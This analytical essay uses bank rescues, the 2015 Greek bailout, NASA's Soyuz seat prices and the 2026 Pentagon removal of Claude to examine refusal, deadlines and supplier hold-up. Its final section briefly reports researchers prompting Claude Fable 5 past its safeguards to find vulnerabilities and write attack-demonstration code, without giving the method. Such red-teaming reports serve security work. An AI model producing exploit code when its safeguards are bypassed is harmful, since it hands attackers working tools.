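*Legislative Bulletin* describes the rescue part of the final bill as "essentially identical" to the rejected one apart from deposit insurance. Congress had won its improvements to the Treasury's plan before the first vote, while it could still change the text. The refusal brought extra protection for depositors and a package of tax measures. The Congressional Budget Office (2008) estimated that the division containing most of the tax relief would add $107.1 billion to deficits over ten years. The second bill was better for someone with $200,000 in one bank account, but worse for a member who had voted no because the rescue cost too much.

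It is less clear why 58 House members changed their minds. Some may have wanted the new provisions, and the market may have frightened others. On 30 September the Securities and Exchange Commission also eased its guidance on how firms should value assets that nobody was buying, which addressed a separate conservative complaint. The worsening consequences of refusal may have swayed House members, as they may have swayed Oregon's voters.

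The Treasury soon dropped the plan it had been anxious to pass. On 14 October it announced that it would buy shares in banks instead, starting with $125 billion for nine large ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil* (2009), the Treasury had spent or committed about $350 billion by January 2009, none of it through the planned auctions of troubled assets. It bought the bank shares under a clause covering "any other financial instrument", which was not in the three-page draft. The ten days of bargaining before the first vote had therefore produced the wording the rescue relied on, which is good evidence that some delay was worthwhile even in a real emergency.

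### Greece votes no

Greece's creditors negotiated through three institutions, the European Commission, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Greece's bailout programme was due to expire at the end of June 2015, and RTTNews (2015) reported that a €1.6 billion payment to the IMF was due on 30 June. On 26 June the creditors offered to extend the programme by five months in return for reforms. NewsMobile's *Greece creditors offer five-month bailout extension* (2015) put the offer at €12 billion, while Business Post's *Creditors offer Greece five-month bailout extension* put it at €15.5 billion. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, called the offer "extraordinarily generous". Alexis Tsipras, the Greek prime minister, objected to "blackmail and ultimatums" and called a referendum.

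On 28 June the ECB refused to raise its limit on the emergency loans that were keeping Greek banks open. The government closed the banks the next day and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. The bailout programme then expired, and the offer on the ballot had lapsed by the time about 61% of voters rejected it on 5 July.

Tsipras had also weakened his own refusal. In a letter of 30 June, the Hellenic Republic (2015) told the creditors it was prepared to accept their list of reforms with amendments, as part of a wider deal that included a new loan. The creditors therefore had good reason to doubt that a No vote would lead to a final refusal. After the vote, the government sent a new proposal that came closer to the creditors' June terms on privatisation and pensions. The creditors' *Initial review by the institutions of the reform commitments* (2015) accepted the proposal as a basis for talks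 but judged that its measures would no longer meet the earlier budget targets, because the economy and the banks had deteriorated so much.

Eurozone leaders then met in Brussels. A draft from the afternoon of 12 July raised the possibility of Greece leaving the euro temporarily, but the final statement left this out. Sven Giegold's *Compromise with the Greek government* (2015) compares the two texts. The table below compares the creditors' last June list, headed *Greece* (2015), with the terms in the Euro Summit (2015) statement and the August agreement that followed. The ballot referred to a version submitted a day before the June list. The primary surplus is what a government has left over before it pays interest on its debt.

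| | Offered in June | Accepted in July and August |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | €12bn or €15.5bn over five months | Up to €86bn over three years |
| Primary surplus, 2015 to 2018 (% of GDP) | 1, 2, 3, 3.5 | −0.25, 0.5, 1.75, 3.5 |
| Lower sales tax on islands | Ends on 1 July 2015 | Ends by the close of 2016 |
| Farmers' diesel subsidy | Abolished | Abolished in two steps by October 2016 |
| State assets | Sell those already in the privatisation fund | Also set up a new fund, under European supervision, to raise €50bn |
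| Electricity grid company | Sell | Sell, unless another measure would do as much for competition |
| Labour law | Review, with any changes needing creditors' agreement | Similar, with a ban on returning to certain past policies |
| New legislation | Consult creditors on the listed reforms | Get creditors' agreement to relevant bills before parliament sees them |
| Existing debt | No finished offer | Possibly longer to repay, but no cut in the amount owed |

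Greece's biggest gain appears to be the lower surplus targets, which add up to 2% of GDP for 2015 to 2017 instead of 6%. But even the easier 2015 target required tax rises or spending cuts worth 1.25% of GDP, because the August *Memorandum of Understanding for a three-year ESM programme* (2015) forecast a primary deficit of about 1.5% of GDP that year without new measures. The larger loan was also only partly a gain, since up to €25 billion of it was for repairing or winding up banks, whose condition had worsened sharply during the crisis, according to the Eurogroup (2015), the committee of eurozone finance ministers.

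Greece gained time on taxes and a much longer period of secure funding. In exchange, it gave up a good deal of control over its assets and legislation, after two weeks with its banks shut. On balance, refusal seems to have made the terms worse.

The June offer would have run out in November, though, and Greece would then have needed another loan on terms nobody can know. The European Commission (2015) said the June deal was also meant to cover future financing and the sustainability of Greece's debt, and that it went unfinished because the Greek government walked out. The table may therefore understate the burden the June offer would have brought.

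### Coming back after a refusal

Greece may have weakened its position by returning to the talks. *Search Deterrence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2016) models sellers who make it harder or more expensive for customers to come back after looking elsewhere. An earlier version of the paper lists exploding offers, discounts for buying now and deposits for the right to buy later as ways to do this. Under mild conditions, each seller profits from deterring search. Customers end up with products that suit them less well and often pay more.

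A seller may do this even without planning to. A customer who comes back has probably found nothing better, so the seller can charge her more. Customers who foresee this don't look elsewhere, so in many cases the first offer works like an exploding offer. Greece's creditors could similarly infer in July that a government that had won its referendum and still came back for a loan did not want to leave the euro.

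The House also reversed its refusal, and its members got more than before. The bill's sponsors had been 12 votes short of a majority and feared a financial collapse, so they had reason to offer sweeteners. Greece's creditors presented themselves as far less exposed. "The risks of not concluding swiftly the negotiations remain fully with Greece," according to the Euro Summit statement. The setter model leaves out this difference because it includes only the harm a refusal does to the approver. When a refusal would also hurt the proposer, the approver can get something in return for agreeing.

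### Whose deadline is it?

A deadline comes from events if the proposer couldn't move it. The run on money-market funds set such a deadline, since no official had chosen the run. Greece's deadlines were more mixed. Its IMF payment had a fixed date, and Jeroen Dijsselbloem, who chaired the Eurogroup, said a deal had to come that weekend because several parliaments needed time to approve it. But NewsMobile noted that the proposed extension would have been the third since December, so the programme's expiry date could clearly move. The ECB, one of the three institutions behind the June terms, also controlled the emergency loans. However, it could lend only to solvent banks, and a deal affected whether the Greek banks were solvent.

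An approver should therefore ask what happens at the deadline and who decides it. If an AI drafted the plan, she should also ask where the date came from. "The council must act by Friday" might come from a statute, the official's instructions, the supplier's contract or a mistake by the model.

She can also ask for a smaller deal that covers only the urgent part, and a proposer who also fears the deadline has a reason to agree. The Euro Summit put Greece's total needs at €82 billion to €86 billion, but only €12 billion of that was needed by mid-August. On 27 June Greece had asked for a short extension to cover the referendum, and the other finance ministers refused. Their refusal suggests that they were willing to use the deadline, but it doesn't prove that they invented it. Lenders may reasonably worry that one stopgap will lead to another and that the reforms will never happen.

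Demands that have little to do with the emergency are another warning sign. The Euro Summit's conditions covered Sunday trading, pharmacy ownership and bakeries, none of which would help banks reopen that month. Yanis Varoufakis, Greece's finance minister until the day after the referendum, saw the whole agreement as coercion. *The Euro-Summit 'Agreement' annotated by Yanis Varoufakis* (2015) explains the agreement's call to "rebuild trust" as a demand for "new stringent austerity". The creditors could answer that they were lending a vast sum and needed the Greek economy to grow enough to repay it. In the US case, the ban on court review looks like a similarly unrelated demand, although lawsuits might have slowed the purchases.

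The urgency was probably real in both cases, and the proposers used it. A real emergency is a good time to attach other demands, because the approver has no time for a long argument about them. *Legislative Bulletin* warned that measures passed in a crisis tend to become permanent.

An approver who can't tell whether a deadline is real can give an approval that she can later withdraw, which was one of the remedies in Niederle and Roth's experiment. Congress tried this by holding back the last $350 billion of the bank rescue, but its power to stop that money was weak because it required a resolution that the president could veto. Greece had even less freedom. Its creditors would not open negotiations on the loan until it passed the first laws, which were due by 15 July, three days after the date on the summit statement.

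## Soyuz seats: what a supplier can charge once the alternative is gone

Greece lost its fallback within weeks, but a buyer can also lose one slowly, by adapting to a single supplier until leaving becomes too expensive. NASA retired the Space Shuttle in July 2011, and until 2020 it could send astronauts to the International Space Station only by buying seats on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft. The price of a seat rose from $22 million in 2006 to $90 million in October 2020. Explanations for the increase include *hold-up* (demanding better terms after the other side has committed itself), inflation and Russia's manufacturing costs.

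### How hold-up works

Suppose an AI planner is worth 100 a year to a city and a rival's planner is worth 90. The supplier can charge up to 10 more than the rival before the city prefers the rival. The city signs up, builds its procedures around the planner, stores its records in the supplier's format and trains its staff. Switching would now cost 35. For the coming year the rival is therefore worth only 55, and the supplier can charge up to 45 more than the rival does:

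**largest premium = value of current supplier − value of rival + cost of switching.**

The planner is no better than before, and the rival still offers the same product at the same price.

The city would pay the 35 only once, so the supplier can't charge 45 extra forever. If the city will need a planner for five more years, switching pays off once a steady premium exceeds 17 a year (the original 10, plus a fifth of 35).

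Instead of raising its price, a supplier that can influence the plans could shift them in its own favor. By the earlier square-root formula, if the gap between plan and fallback widens from 10 to 45, the departure the city will tolerate roughly doubles, from 3.2 to 6.7.

A city loses most when it doesn't foresee its own dependence. If it sees the dependence coming, it can bargain before it commits, while suppliers are still competing for its business. A supplier that expects to collect an extra 35 later may offer a discount of up to 35 to win the contract.

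Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explained hold-up with an example in which the supplier is at risk. A publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day to use a printing press, which just covers the owner's $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 in fixed costs. Once the owner has installed the press, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can therefore cut its payment to just above $3,500, and the owner will still do better by accepting than by switching customers. Klein and colleagues call the $2,000 difference an *appropriable quasi-rent*, the part of an asset's earnings that one customer can take because nobody else would pay as much.

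The press owner can also claim breakdowns and demand more money, since a newspaper can't wait a week for another printer. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers don't. A book can come out later, so its publisher can use a press anywhere in the country.

There may be many presses and many publishers before the deal, but a side that invests in one particular partner has few good alternatives afterwards. The economist Oliver Williamson used the term *asset specificity* for the degree to which an investment loses value outside one relationship.

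### What NASA paid

NASA bought one Soyuz seat a year from 2006 to 2008 and six a year from 2009. Most of the prices below for seats up to mid-2017 come from a 2013 audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), *NASA’s Efforts to Maximize Research on the International Space Station*. The price for a further batch, running to the end of 2017, comes from NASA. Later prices come from two other OIG reports, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program* (2016) and *NASA’s Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019), except for the price of the last seat, which comes from SpaceNews.

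| Date of flight | Price per seat | NASA's other way to fly astronauts |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $22m | Shuttle |
| 2010 | $25m | Shuttle |
| First half of 2011 | $28m | Shuttle, until July |
| Second half of 2011 | $43m | None |
| 2014 | $55.6m | None |
| 2015 | $60m | None |
| 2016 to June 2017 | $71m | None |
| Further seats to the end of 2017 | $76.3m | None |
| 2018 | $82m | None |
| September 2019 and April 2020 | $86m | None |
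| October 2020 | $90.25m | Crew Dragon, about to start regular flights |

By July 2019 NASA had bought 70 seats for itself and its partners, at a total cost of about $3.9 billion.

Refusing to buy seats would have wasted much of a far larger investment, the roughly $60 billion NASA had spent building the station. In 2019 NASA OIG estimated that cutting the crew of the American-run segment from four to one would reduce research over six months from 1,786 hours to 143. NASA couldn't get a replacement quickly either, because a new Soyuz took three years to build.

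The price began to rise before the Shuttle stopped flying. In May 2009, according to SatNews' *Soyuz Ferrying Function Requires More Millions* (2009), NASA agreed to pay $51 million a seat for flights after 2012, about double the 2010 price. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, was therefore charging more for the same ride in years when NASA would have no alternative, which is the best evidence for hold-up in the series.

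Roscosmos raised the price each time NASA needed a new contract, but it didn't break existing ones, so this isn't hold-up in the strict sense that Klein and colleagues had in mind. Still, NASA was in much the same position as the city, because it had built something that was worth very little without a particular service.

### Costs, inflation and the rouble

Higher costs explain at least some of the jump in 2011. NASA's station staff told NASA OIG that Russia had to modernise its factories to meet the extra demand. A NASA spokesman similarly said in The Moscow Times' *Cost of U.S. Astronauts' Ride on Russian Rockets Soars* that Russia needed to build more capsules. This is a good explanation for one large increase, but a weaker one for why the price then doubled again by 2019, when NASA was no longer expanding its orders.

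Mike Suffredini, who managed NASA's station programme, said that the original price had been very fair and that the increases only reflected Russian inflation. NASA officials gave the same reason for an increase announced in March 2011, according to AP's *Russian rocket ride* (2011). But the increases don't match the timing of inflation well. Russian consumer prices rose by about 10% a year between 2006 and 2010, while seat prices rose by about 3% a year. After 2011, inflation was lower on average, but seat prices rose by about 9% a year. Some of that rise may have been catching up with earlier inflation, because the contracts set prices years ahead.

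Exchange rates make inflation an even weaker explanation for the price rise. NASA agreed to the $86 million price in March 2018, when a dollar bought about twice as many roubles as in 2011. The dollar price had also doubled since late 2011, so Roscosmos was getting about four times as many roubles for each seat, while Russian consumer prices had risen by only about half. Unless Soyuz costs rose much faster than other Russian prices, Roscosmos was earning considerably more on each seat.

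Yet Roscosmos seems to have charged much less than it could have. Aviation Week's *Russia Sets 9% Rise In NASA’s Soyuz Seat Price* called the increase to $55.8 million surprisingly small for a seller about to have a monopoly. NASA was spending $3 billion to $4 billion a year to operate the station, and six seats at $80 million each would have cost $480 million of that.

Roscosmos had reasons to limit what it charged for seats. The Space Review describes Russia's civil space programme as critically dependent on American money after the Soviet collapse, and NASA and Roscosmos each wanted the other's crew aboard to help run the station. A much higher price might also have persuaded Congress to pay for an American replacement sooner.

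Congress was slow to fund an alternative to Soyuz. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of the Commercial Crew Program* (2013) reports that Congress provided only 38% of the money originally requested for commercial crew spacecraft for 2011 to 2013, and that NASA delayed the first crewed flight from 2015 to at least 2017. Technical problems then caused further delays. NASA ended up paying about $1 billion for 12 more Soyuz seats on flights after 2017.

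NASA would have had to pay for seats on any other spacecraft too, so not all of that money was lost. Space Daily's *Audit criticizes NASA for payments to Boeing in human spaceflight program* quotes the Inspector General's estimates of about $55 million a seat for SpaceX's Crew Dragon and $90 million for Boeing's Starliner. NASA would have saved about $300 million if it could have bought all 12 seats at SpaceX's price, but nothing at Boeing's.

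NASA had few options left when it made its final Soyuz purchase. In autumn 2019 it asked American companies for crew transport in 2020, and it reports that none replied. NASA paid $90.25 million for a Soyuz seat and, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA, Roscosmos Agree on One More Soyuz Seat*, also agreed to carry 800 kg of Russian cargo.

Crew Dragon carried its first astronauts in May 2020, and in 2022 the two agencies began swapping seats without payment, an American on a Soyuz for a Russian on a Crew Dragon. The end of payments is what hold-up theory would predict once NASA had an alternative. But a swap has no price, so it doesn't show how much of the $90 million was due to NASA's earlier lack of an alternative.

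Dependence probably raised the price a good deal, especially after 2011. Nobody has published Roscosmos's costs, so it's hard to be more precise.

### The argument over Fisher Body

Economists' standard example of hold-up is harder to assess. In 1919 General Motors (GM) signed a ten-year contract to buy car bodies from Fisher Body, and in 1926 it bought the whole company. In the usual account, GM did so because demand for closed metal bodies grew much faster than expected and Fisher exploited the contract. Fisher, it says, had little reason to be efficient because the contract set prices at cost plus a percentage, and it refused to put its plants beside GM's.

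Klein's *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988) revisited the Fisher case and described his work on hold-up as an extension of Ronald Coase's 1937 article on why firms exist. Coase didn't welcome the extension, and argued in 2000 that the Fisher hold-up had never happened. GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, Fisher had built plants near GM's, and GM wanted the Fisher brothers more closely involved in its own management. He also thought suppliers usually stayed honest because they wanted future business. Klein replied that the contract had worked well until demand outgrew it, and that Fisher then resisted building a plant GM wanted in Flint, Michigan.

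The two men disagreed about what GM and Fisher did in private negotiations in the 1920s, and the surviving record is consistent with both accounts. Soyuz is a better test because auditors published the prices and the date when the alternative disappeared. Fisher Body is mainly useful as a warning against seeing hold-up in every merger or price rise.

### Depending on one AI planner

The city's switching cost of 35 is an invented number, but it has recognisable parts. Suppose they are as follows.

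| What ties the city to its planner | Cost of moving to a rival | Does regular use of a second supplier help? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures and software tuned to one system | 15 | Yes, if the city tunes them for both |
| Records in the supplier's format | 12 | No, unless the city keeps its own usable copy |
| Staff trained on one system | 8 | Yes, if they use both |
| Lost in-house skill | 0 | No |

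If the city uses both planners regularly, its switching cost falls from 35 to 12, and the largest premium for the year falls from 45 to 22. A usable copy of its records would bring the premium back down to 10. In this example, keeping a second planner ready would be worth up to 23 a year. A contract with an unused second supplier would do much less, because the city would still have to rebuild its procedures and retrain its staff.

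A city doesn't need its own planning skill to switch from one AI planner to another, so the loss of that skill is easy to overlook. The loss matters when the city wants to plan without AI, perhaps because every supplier has raised its prices or the same fault affects them all. The remedy is to keep some human planners in practice, but a second supplier might speed up the loss by making them look unnecessary.

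The company that supplies the planner sets the premium, whether or not the AI system has aims of its own. An official may also want to stop using it for reasons unrelated to price, as the Pentagon did with Claude in 2026, and will face the same switching costs.

### What second sourcing cost NASA

In 2014 NASA gave Boeing a $4.2 billion contract and SpaceX a $2.6 billion one. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* explains that NASA wanted two different spacecraft in case one ran late or had to stop flying.

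Picking two companies was a wise precaution. NASA certified Crew Dragon in 2020, but Starliner had such severe problems on its crewed test flight in June 2024 that NASA classified the flight in its most serious category of mishap. According to NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, Starliner probably won't be certified before 2027, and NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience in spaceflight. If NASA had picked only Boeing, the more experienced company, it might still be buying Soyuz seats.

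But a buyer that wants to keep a second supplier gives that supplier bargaining power. In 2016 Boeing asked for higher prices on four future missions than its fixed-price contract allowed, and NASA agreed to pay an extra $287.2 million. In return Boeing promised shorter production times, which NASA wanted because it feared a gap in flights. Several officials told NASA's inspector general that keeping Boeing in the programme was a significant reason for paying. Senior managers believed Boeing couldn't afford to continue without the extra money. The inspector general judged that $187 million of it was unnecessary, and found that NASA had never asked SpaceX whether it could fill the gap.

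The wish for two suppliers may also have affected safety. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that it influenced discussions of Starliner's risks, and that keeping the programme alive sometimes took priority over safety.

NASA still depends on one American company to fly its crews. It hasn't contracted for enough flights to staff the station through 2030, and Welborn (2026) reports in *Boeing’s Starliner to Get Starring Role in NASA’s Spaceflight Plans* that SpaceX will retire Crew Dragon by then. Boeing is preparing Starliner for a fourth test flight, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Doubles Down On The Boeing CST-100 Starliner*. NASA's spacesuit programme had similar trouble when one of its two suppliers, Collins, left in June 2024. Exterra JSC's *NASA OIG* reports that the Inspector General concluded NASA could no longer rely on competition to control costs.

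A buyer with two sellers may still depend on a single source. Boeing had acquired some Soyuz seats in a legal settlement with the spacecraft's manufacturer, and it sold five of them to NASA for $74.7 million each, less than the $82 million Roscosmos was charging for 2018. But an accident that grounded Soyuz would have made both companies' seats useless. A city that buys two AI planners should check whether both run on the same company's model.

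### Contracts, ownership and reputation

A long contract can fix the price before the buyer becomes dependent, but NASA's Soyuz contracts did this for only a few years at a time. The Boeing episode shows that the price can rise even under a fixed-price contract if the buyer changes its requirements or fears losing the supplier. Klein and colleagues add that a supplier can break an enforceable contract and still profit, because the buyer can't wait for a court to rule.

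Quality is even harder to fix by contract than price. A contract can set a price per plan and guarantee a minimum uptime, but a buyer would struggle to specify what makes a plan good or prove that a software update made the plans slightly worse. The most useful clauses are probably those that make leaving easier, such as a right to export records and to keep using the old version while switching suppliers.

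Ownership is another way to deal with these gaps, because the owner of an asset can decide whatever the contract doesn't mention. Few cities could buy an AI company, but many could run a model with downloadable weights on computers they control. The developer can't then raise the price of that copy or withdraw it. But the city has to maintain the system itself and may come to depend on the few employees who know how. Managers of a supplier that is bought outright may also put less effort into improving the business, because they no longer control it.

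Reputation restrains a supplier that wants to be hired again. Suppose the city's supplier makes a profit of 10 a year at the original price. Raising the premium from 10 to 45 would bring in an extra 35, but the city would leave at the end of the year. The supplier does better by keeping the original price if it expects the city to stay for more than three and a half years beyond that year. It has more to lose if other customers would notice and leave too. They are much more likely to notice a price rise than a gradual decline in quality.

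Roscosmos had less reason to worry about future sales because NASA was openly paying American companies to replace it, and a low price would not have kept NASA's business for long. Any buyer that plans to leave its supplier has this problem, and it should settle the terms for its remaining years before announcing the plan.

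## Two withdrawals of Claude in 2026: the Pentagon's removal and the June suspension

In 2026 the US government twice cut off access to Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. In February it told the military to stop using Claude, which staff relied on for classified work, and the military needed about seven months to move off it. In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models three days after their release. Users lost those models within hours but could switch to an older one the same evening.

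### How the Pentagon came to depend on one model

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's approval process for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. No other company's model was cleared for classified networks until early 2026.

Air Force Times reports that Claude quickly became part of the military's daily work. Staff used it to search large datasets and write software. Palantir, a defence contractor, had also built it into Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent acting alone, and that it was not connected to weapons.

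The Pentagon's leaders seem not to have noticed how much they depended on Claude until January 2026. After US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the question as routine, while the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wondered what would happen if the software went down or refused a request during the next raid. He said that when he raised this with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership".

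Michael later called it a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", whether or not it had a dispute with the supplier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his example that if the sole model fell behind its rivals, it would leave troops with a worse tool. He also acknowledged that other AI companies had pursued business customers less aggressively than Anthropic, which had sent engineers to work alongside its customers. The Pentagon had become dependent without planning to, by choosing the supplier that was most useful at the time.

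### The dispute over two limits

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes".

In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the two exceptions covered broad areas of use and had nothing to do with operational decisions. Anthropic also argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

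In the setter model's terms, Anthropic was the proposer. It offered Claude with two limits, and the Pentagon could accept or reject that offer. The limits were company policy, and nothing in the reporting suggests that Claude was pursuing aims of its own. Even Michael, who feared that Claude might refuse mid-operation, worried that Anthropic might have trained it to do so or that a rogue developer might tamper with it.

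The dispute doesn't fit the usual pattern of hold-up either, since the customer asked for the new terms. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, reports that the Pentagon asked Anthropic early in the year to remove some of Claude's limits. But dependence can also help a supplier keep terms that a customer with alternatives would have bargained away. Michael said "I need redundancy," and his remedy was to bring in OpenAI, xAI and Google on identical terms.

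The Pentagon set Anthropic a deadline of 27 February 2026. About an hour before it passed, President Trump announced that federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk to national security. His post, reproduced in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), also barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". According to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to transfer its services to another provider and called the decision final.

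The refusal could not take effect at once. The US attacked Iran that weekend, and sources confirmed to CBS News that the military used Claude in the attack and kept using it afterwards (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran off Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

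### What leaving cost

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". The harder parts were dealing with everything people had built around Claude and getting permission to use its replacement.

Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. An official said staff were now doing some of Claude's work, such as querying large datasets, by hand in tools like Excel. Developers stood to lose the agents they had built to sift through data. Maven relied on prompts and workflows that its builders had written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the platform as well as replace the model.

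Some of the burden of replacing Claude doesn't show up in anyone's budget. Kahn pointed out that people who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers needed a second look. With a new model, they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Many staff thought the changeover was a waste. One contractor called Claude "the best" and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. The complaints came in the first weeks of the changeover from people who didn't want it, and the praise came from the official who had pushed for it, so neither shows which model was better.

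Another official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's own platform, GenAI.mil, which didn't let users build agents or connect AI to their inboxes. Putting Claude on that platform wouldn't have removed those limits, so the comparison doesn't measure what the Pentagon gave up.

Some users responded by stalling. A Pentagon technologist said staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting on a settlement before the six months were up.

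Suppose Claude is worth 100 a month to an office and working by hand is worth 20. A new model will be nearly as good as Claude, but rebuilding the office's workflows for it takes six months. If the office loses Claude without notice, it loses 80 a month for six months, or 480. With six months' notice, it can rebuild while Claude is still running and lose none of that. If it spends the first four of those months hoping for a settlement, the rebuild will still need four more months at the deadline, and the office will lose 320.

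Now suppose the rebuilding costs 150 in staff time, which a settlement would save. If a settlement is as likely as not, waiting saves 75 and costs 160 on average. Waiting is worthwhile only if the office thinks a settlement is more than twice as likely as no settlement, or if it expects the Pentagon to extend the deadline for offices that aren't ready. Staff who stalled therefore showed that they doubted the refusal would hold. They also made it harder to carry out, because every office without a replacement gave the Pentagon another reason to extend the deadline.

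### Seven months instead of six

The Pentagon continued with the removal. On 3 September a senior official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. A week later Michael said that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or something else.

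According to 정, the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to finish removing them by the end of August, and 정 attributes the delay of about two months to the number of systems that contained Claude. But 5 October is just over a month after the end of August, which is closer to the figure in Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

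The date of Maven's move is harder to establish. Michael said in September that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC account, as 정 relays it, hints at a later move without stating one, since it names Maven among the places where Claude was installed and attributes the late finish to how widely the model had spread. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on 8 June that the department was still testing replacements across its classified systems. These accounts can all be true if Maven moved early and other systems held up the rest. Given Stanley's remark in March, Maven could hardly have started moving before late April, so Michael's "months ago" probably means between then and July.

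On 14 October Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, reported that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, had told CBS that the change hadn't hampered operations. Sankar and Michael both had reasons to make the change sound easy, since Sankar was speaking as a supplier whose Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, and Michael had led the failed negotiations.

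Still, the Pentagon finished in about seven months, though Saunders had estimated 12 to 18 months for certification alone. One likely reason is that the Pentagon was waiting for its own approval. It sets its own certification rules, so it can move a replacement to the front of the queue, whereas NASA couldn't make a Soyuz in less than three years. The checking may have been less thorough as a result, though no report says so.

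Willing rivals also helped the Pentagon. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. By April, small defence AI companies were getting calls from generals and investors, according to *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026). But the Pentagon didn't get everything it wanted from these rivals. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted unrestricted use, then hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public.

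Anthropic also cooperated with the removal. Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations", and Claude kept working through the phase-out. If Anthropic had switched it off on 28 February, the Pentagon would have had to test its fallback in the first days of a war. The refusal was late and difficult, but the Pentagon carried it out, and it now has several suppliers instead of one, which should make its next refusal easier.

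### Refusing a supplier and punishing it

Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that does business with the military, when the Pentagon could have ended only its own contract.

That changes who looks like the proposer. In February the Pentagon had made its own take-it-or-leave-it demand that Anthropic drop the limits by the deadline. If refusing had meant losing only the contract, Anthropic would have been risking $200 million, but it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Whatever Hegseth's motive, the blacklist made refusal far more expensive for Anthropic, which still refused. Romer and Rosenthal assumed a proposer could not make refusal more expensive.

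Two courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. Hegseth had used two laws to label Anthropic a risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations, along with Trump's government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order left the military free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

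On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk after it refused to allow the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including review by the full court.

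Lin's distinction between leaving a supplier and ruining it is useful to any buyer of AI systems. A buyer needs the power to walk away, which her ruling fully protects. It doesn't need the power to ruin the supplier, and having that power may backfire, because other companies might hesitate to sell to a customer that could do the same to them. The Pentagon's answer is that a supplier inside other contractors' systems is still in the military's supply chain, so ending its own contract would have removed only part of the risk. That justifies keeping Claude out of military work, but not the most far-reaching part of the policy, which was to stop contractors from using Claude in their unrelated civilian business.

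### Three days after release

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners who used it to find and fix security flaws.

Amazon researchers then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The government learned of this. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

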